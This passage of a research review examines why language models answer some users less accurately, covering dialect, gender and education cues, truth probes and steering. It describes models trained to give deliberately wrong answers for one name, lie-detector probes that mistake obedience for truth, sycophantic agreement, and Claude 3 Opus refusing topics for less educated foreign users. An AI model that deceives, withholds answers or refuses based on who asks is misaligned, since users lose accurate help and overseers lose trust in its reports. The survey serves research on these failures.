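Diagnostic accuracy fell by similar amounts across the alterations. Swapping the patient's gender reduced it as much as putting the whole text in lower case, even though the swap leaves a case just as easy to read. The losses are therefore hard to attribute to reading difficulty, or to any one kind of patient. The models may have seen the exam questions in training and done worse with any change to the original wording. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of general brittleness and do not claim that a given alteration will reliably push answers in one direction.

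Some of their results do concern identity. Adding extra spaces caused about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients, even though the spaces make both groups' messages equally hard to read. When the researchers removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender, the alterations affected patients guessed to be female differently from those guessed to be male. But the models had to base their guesses on something in the message, such as the symptoms or the patient's circumstances, and those could affect the advice directly.

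### Misreading or inferred identity?

To separate the two causes, researchers need to vary the wording of the question and the cue to the user's identity independently. Suppose a user asks for help in AAVE, then pastes in a question written in Standard English. The question is no harder to read, so any loss of accuracy would come from who seems to be asking. Now suppose a user writes in Standard English and pastes in a question that a friend wrote in AAVE. The user no longer seems to speak the dialect, so a loss of accuracy would point to misreading.

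Haq and Saldías (2026) ran something close to the first half of this design in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from their openings. The openings were always in Standard English, but the instruction to complete them was in Standard English, AAVE or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English). In other conditions, the prompt stated the user's race or nationality in Standard English.

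When the instruction was written in dialect, refusals almost disappeared and the completions were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text. When the user was instead described as Black, refusals rose and the completions were less similar to the original. Dialect alone therefore did not make the answers worse on this measure, but similarity to Wikipedia is not the same as accuracy. The researchers also used only one instruction for each dialect, which they wrote with help from a language model.

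Reusens and colleagues instead told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, and tested each writer's prompts with both the true label and the false one. The table shows accuracy on the tasks with one correct answer.

| Model | Native writer, true label | Native writer, false label | Non-native writer, false label | Non-native writer, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
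| GPT-4o | 94% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% | 63% | 87% | 63% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 83% | 83% | 83% | 82% |

The non-native label lowered Sonnet's accuracy by about 25 points, partly because Sonnet sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Indonesian. The actual writing changed its accuracy by no more than one point. Haiku lost about two points under the non-native label, partly because it discussed the options instead of choosing one. GPT-4o's small gap stayed the same whatever the label, so it probably came from the prompts themselves. However, the label was an explicit instruction about the user, which is a much stronger cue than a few awkward phrases.

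Lin, Mao and colleagues had the model restate each question in Standard English before answering. Accuracy generally rose for both versions of the questions, but accuracy on the restated AAVE versions stayed below accuracy on the Standard English versions that had not been restated. Either misreading or a response to the writer's identity could explain this result, because a model that misreads a question will also restate it wrongly, and the original wording remains in the context as a cue to identity. The result would be easier to interpret if a person restated the question and the dialect appeared only in the surrounding conversation.

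The models' errors show that they misread some prompts. When an AAVE prompt told GPT-4o "you gon' write a python function" and gave the function's name, the model took this as a general statement, not as an instruction to use that name. Double negatives and comparisons such as "half as much as he be runnin'" also caused mistakes.

Yang argues that models recognize the meaning of dialect, because a separate model that measures similarity in meaning gave high scores to dialect texts paired with their Standard English versions. Pairs of tweets in AAVE and Standard English averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But two versions of a maths problem could score highly even if the model solving it misunderstood a detail, such as who has half as many apples.

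Researchers have also compared dialect with text that is hard to read but doesn't suggest which community the writer belongs to. Lin, Mao and colleagues added spelling and word errors to the Standard English questions until the models predicted the text as poorly as they predicted AAVE. The two larger models they tested this way still did worse on AAVE. In Yang's comparison, AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

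Unfamiliar text therefore doesn't explain the whole gap in accuracy, but the rest is not necessarily a response to the user's identity. Misunderstanding a grammatical construction can change the meaning of a question, whereas a reader can correct a typing error letter by letter. Models normally split unusual spellings into more tokens, but Yang ruled this out as the cause of the gap. When Yang fed all text to nine models one character at a time, the gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four.

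Yang found no consistent sign that preference training teaches models to serve some speakers worse. Ten reward models, which score answers during training, rated the same correct answer after each version of a question. On average, they scored it higher after the Standard English version for programming questions and after the AAVE version for logic and planning questions, but the differences were small.

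*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different cues to the same identity have the same effect. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, legal and salary advice that should not depend on race. They signaled that the user was Black through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or AAVE. GPT-5 nano translated the requests into AAVE, and a native speaker reviewed the translations.

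If the models were inferring the user's race and acting on it, all four cues should have shifted the answers to the same questions. Names and labels had similar effects, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the effects of AAVE correlated with those of the other cues at only 0.49 on average. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how strongly each cue signals the group and partly to the language that comes with it. The study measured changes in advice, not accuracy, but its results suggest that inferred race is unlikely to explain all of dialect's effect on answers.

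## When an answer gets worse, does the model still hold the right one?

A model that answers a science question correctly for one user and wrongly for another can evidently produce the right answer. It doesn't follow that the model represents that answer as true while it gives the wrong one. Three different things could be happening inside it:

- The model computes the right answer but outputs another.
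- Something in the prompt stops it from computing the right answer.
- It never favored the right answer by much, and a small change in the prompt tipped the balance.

Accuracy scores look the same in all three cases, so researchers search the model's activations for the right answer. They have mostly done this with models that were playing a role or agreeing with a mistaken user. Applying the results to users with little schooling relies on analogy.

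### Training models to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a rule that produced systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum is true only if its first digit is one too high, so 31 + 47 = 88 counts as true and 31 + 47 = 78 as false.

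The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answer, and applied them to Bob's prompts. The model gives the correct answer to Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's answer. These differ in Bob's prompts, where the probes mostly identified the correct answer while the model gave Bob's answer.

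Mallen and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true item above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks the items backwards gets less than 0.5. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement a probe achieves:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

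These figures come mainly from middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers, which would fit a model that computes the true answer first and switches to Bob's in later layers. The small network that Joshi and colleagues trained on invented arithmetic also encoded both the true and the false result.

Training a model to report what it represents as true raises a similar ambiguity. The model might instead learn to report what a person would believe, since the two agree on every question that people can mark correctly. The probes' success with Bob suggests that a model can represent the truth separately from a person's mistaken view. But if models already give some users the answers those users would believe, they are able to report people's beliefs in place of facts.

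The experiment also made the models likely to keep the right answer, because the same fine-tuning that taught them Bob's mistakes also trained them to answer correctly for Alice. No developer trains a chatbot to answer correctly for educated users and incorrectly for uneducated ones. On SciQ, where Claude 3 Opus lost the most accuracy for less educated foreigners, the best probe recovered only 40% of the gap in the harder test. That figure is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned models didn't answer SciQ questions very differently for Bob than for Alice.

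### Truth probes under role-play

A chatbot normally adopts a role because a prompt asks it to, with no special training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They then scored all the statements with a truth probe.

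When a prompt assigned the character, the probe scored the character's false beliefs as slightly less false than the matched falsehoods, but still not in the range of true statements. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers had little more effect, raising the score of those beliefs by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model whether it was sure, it defended the false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as Darwin.

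More intensive training changed the model further. A method designed to instil a character's whole outlook raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. A biography in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the prompted characters are the closer comparison.

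However, Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message and never probed the model's own false answers. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) probed models' own false answers in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave three open models 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and kept 8,916 answers, half from the roles and half from the ordinary assistant. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, regardless of what the character believes.

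Most of eight earlier probes appeared to work, but every false answer followed a role prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's, so a probe could label the answers correctly from the role alone. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same role prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke an instruction and the incorrect one followed it. For example, they asked for the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct "(13)" with an incorrect "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

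| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

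The first four probes nearly always rated a wrong answer that followed the prompt above a right answer that didn't. The training data for the last probe, the researchers' own, included questions on which the system prompt ordered a wrong answer, so the probe had to learn to tell truth from obedience. Its near-perfect score shows that the activations contained the information needed to tell them apart. So when a probe fails on wrong answers to some group of users, the probe may be at fault. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain. On the newer Gemma 4, for instance, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their special tests but 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt.

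Even the successful probe shows only that the model distinguishes a true answer from a false one after processing it. The model may not have come up with the true answer on its own, just as a person may recognise a correct answer they hadn't thought of themselves.

Longer conversations may also change what a truth probe measures. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a pre-written conversation in which the assistant describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. A direction that had separated true from false answers then ranked false answers above true ones on questions related to the conversation, but still worked for basic science. Lampinen and colleagues had trained the direction to stay accurate when a prompt tells the model to answer everything with the opposite,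 so simple obedience is unlikely to explain the reversal. Text presented as a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect. By analogy, one sentence about a user's schooling should leave the model's representation of ordinary facts intact, while a long exchange in which the model plays along could change its representation of the topic discussed.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

A stated wrong answer influences a model more than a biography does. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven small models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then examined Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer with the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if its computation stopped at a particular layer.

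Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the model began to prefer the correct option at around the 16th to 19th layer, but with the opinion included, it never strongly preferred that option and moved toward the user's instead. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion keeps the model from forming a preference based on facts, which would mean that the model doesn't settle on the right answer and then suppress it. But the logit lens detects only what the model is ready to output. In the Bob experiment, probes detected correct answers that the model was not going to give, and a truth probe might do the same here.

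*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports the view that the model still retrieves the right answer, but a competing signal strengthened by training overrides it. The paper compares attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The heads that retrieve the answer had nearly the same effect in both versions. The ten strongest heads that carry the user's opinion had more than twice the effect after tuning (0.116 on average, up from 0.051).

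The correct answer may become harder to read from a model's hidden layers as the source of the wrong answer becomes more authoritative. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Joswin and colleagues that found this pattern.

### Reading and changing the user's education

A user's schooling can affect an answer only if the model picks it up from the text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether linear probes could detect it in the internal activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B, an older open model. They used language models to generate 4,500 conversations with users who had some schooling, a high-school education or a college education. A probe identified the level with 96% accuracy when the researchers added the start of a sentence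 in which the chatbot states the user's education. Without that addition, probes on the end of the user's last message were 93% accurate. Because models wrote the conversations, the users may be caricatures whose education is easier to detect than that of real people.

Chen and colleagues then changed the model's inference about the user's education without changing the prompt. While the model answered, they repeatedly shifted its activations in ten layers along the probe's direction, toward either college or little schooling. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the education levels on all 30 test questions. But the researchers had chosen questions whose answers might reasonably vary with education, and GPT-4 judged how well a reply matched the user, not whether it was correct.

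One of their examples does involve a factual claim. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. The question was the same both times, so neither clumsy English nor a distracting biography could have caused the change. But this is a single example, and it concerns wealth rather than schooling.

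Interventions like this can also damage a model's answers in general. *Persona Matters* (2026) reports that steering a model along a trait's direction often lowered the quality of its short exam answers, especially in the small model Qwen3-4B, whether the researchers strengthened or weakened the trait. If a shift toward little schooling lowered accuracy, researchers would therefore need to test an equal shift toward college, since a drop in both cases would suggest general damage.

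A brief statement of expertise may affect a model much less than a whole conversation does. In the study of mistaken users, Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. For each of the seven models, this changed the rate of agreement with the wrong answer by at most 4.4 percentage points, and the activations for the three kinds of user largely overlapped. Chen and colleagues instead used conversations that averaged more than seven turns, all written to express the user's background.

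### Five explanations and what each predicts

A model might give some users worse answers for at least five reasons. For each reason, the table predicts how a base model would respond to the same description of the user, what the activations behind a wrong answer would look like, and what kind of wrong answer the model would give.

| Explanation | Base model | Correct answer in the activations | Wrong answers |
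|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating texts written for such readers | Also less accurate | Could be present or absent | Simplified or incomplete |
| Preference training on raters' mistaken beliefs | No less accurate | Could be present or absent | Popular misconceptions |
| Deliberate withholding | No less accurate | As clear as for other users | Evasions, or any wrong option |
| Stereotyped mimicry of the user | Also less accurate | Probably present | Mistakes that such people make |
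| Distraction by added text | Also less accurate | Weaker | No pattern |

Comparing a base model with its chat version takes care because the same prompt effect can change one model's answer and not the other's. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds an answer by its gap, the natural logarithm of the answer's probability minus that of a rival's probability. A prompt's push is the amount by which it shrinks the gap, and the rival can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a myth 30%, the gap is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and a push of 1 puts the myth ahead. If the probabilities are 95% and 1%, the gap is 4.55 and the same push leaves the right answer ahead.

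In these tests, training after the base stage widened the top answer's typical lead over the second-best option by a factor of about two to 20. A chat model could therefore respond to a description of the user as strongly as its base model does and still lose much less accuracy. Measuring how much the description changes the lead would show this response, but accuracy alone would make the chat model look unaffected.

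Writers simplify for children and beginners, and a model trained on their texts would learn to do the same. This needs no preference training, only a base model that adjusts to the people in its context. Yao and colleagues found a related adjustment when they tested 13 versions of five open model families, adding a claim about the answer to each question. In the base models, a professor's claim already influenced answers more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The study also compared five base models with their finished versions, using ten comparisons between kinds of claim on each of four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same kind of claim had more influence on both versions.

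Unlike a biography, these claims named an answer, so the specific prediction about less educated users remains untested. The explanation also fits omissions better than errors. Few books for beginners misstate which gas makes up most of the air, so imitating them should not make a model choose a wrong option in SciQ.

**Raters' mistaken beliefs.** If human raters prefer answers that match their own misconceptions, preference training could teach a model to repeat a misconception to anyone likely to share it. The drop in accuracy should then appear during preference training and mainly affect questions with a popular wrong answer. Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, test this timing indirectly. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three open models, using three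 benchmarks. Before preference training, the instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

Studies disagree about whether models give up their answers more often before or after instruction tuning. When Yang and colleagues argued against a correct answer with reasons and citations, base models abandoned it 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the instruction-tuned versions did. When Yao and colleagues only objected, most base models kept their answers, and every trained version gave them up more often. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found base models more consistent after a user disagreed. Both sets of results suggest that preference training is not the only source of this behavior, since Yang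 and colleagues saw it in base models, and Yao and colleagues saw it increase in instruction-tuned models that had not yet had preference training. But the example replies used for instruction tuning may come from people who share the raters' misconceptions, or from other preference-trained models, so raters' beliefs could still influence the model at that stage.

One explanation is that the model deliberately withholds the right answer and gives another because of who is asking. If so, a good truth probe should find the right answer as easily for a less educated user as for an educated one, and changing only the education level the model infers, as Chen and colleagues did, should restore accuracy. Claude 3 Opus openly withheld answers when it refused to discuss certain topics with less educated foreign users. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues could not run either test on its wrong answers because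 they had no access to its activations.

A positive probe result would not be enough to show intent, because the models that learned to answer differently for the name "Bob" also encoded the truth. Reasoning text that gives the user's schooling as the reason for a worse answer would be better evidence, provided that it reflects how the model reached the answer.

**Stereotyped mimicry** means that the model treats the described user as the implied writer and answers as that person might. Its mistakes should then resemble those of real people with the same background. Rewriting the biography in the third person should reduce these mistakes, because the text reads less like something the user is still writing. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed less with beliefs introduced by "They believe" than by "I believe", which fits this prediction but could equally mean models give more weight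 to the person they are talking to. Some of Claude's replies in the user's own voice are direct signs of mimicry, though such replies were rare in Akpinar and colleagues' tests.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant character to a single direction in a model's activations, and finds that some prompts and conversations move the model away from that character. This suggests a further test for mimicry. When the model answers a less educated user, mimicry should move it away from the assistant character, but withholding an answer might not.

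**Distraction by added text.** Distraction can't explain why Claude did much worse for the less educated of two Iranians with nearly identical biographies. If any extra text lowered accuracy, a neutral passage of the same length would do as much harm as the biography, and the user's education would make no difference. Irrelevant text can still affect answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" gave no information about the right answer, but it pushed models toward B between half as much and just as much as a professor who said the answer was B.

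*The Personalization Trap* (2025) looks for distraction in the reasoning of chatbots that remember their users. A language model classifies the chatbots' errors on questions about emotions, and labels an error "persona distraction" if the reasoning uses any stored information about the user. The label would also apply if a chatbot used the user's schooling as a reason to simplify its answer, withhold it or imitate the user, so it can't distinguish distraction from the other four explanations.
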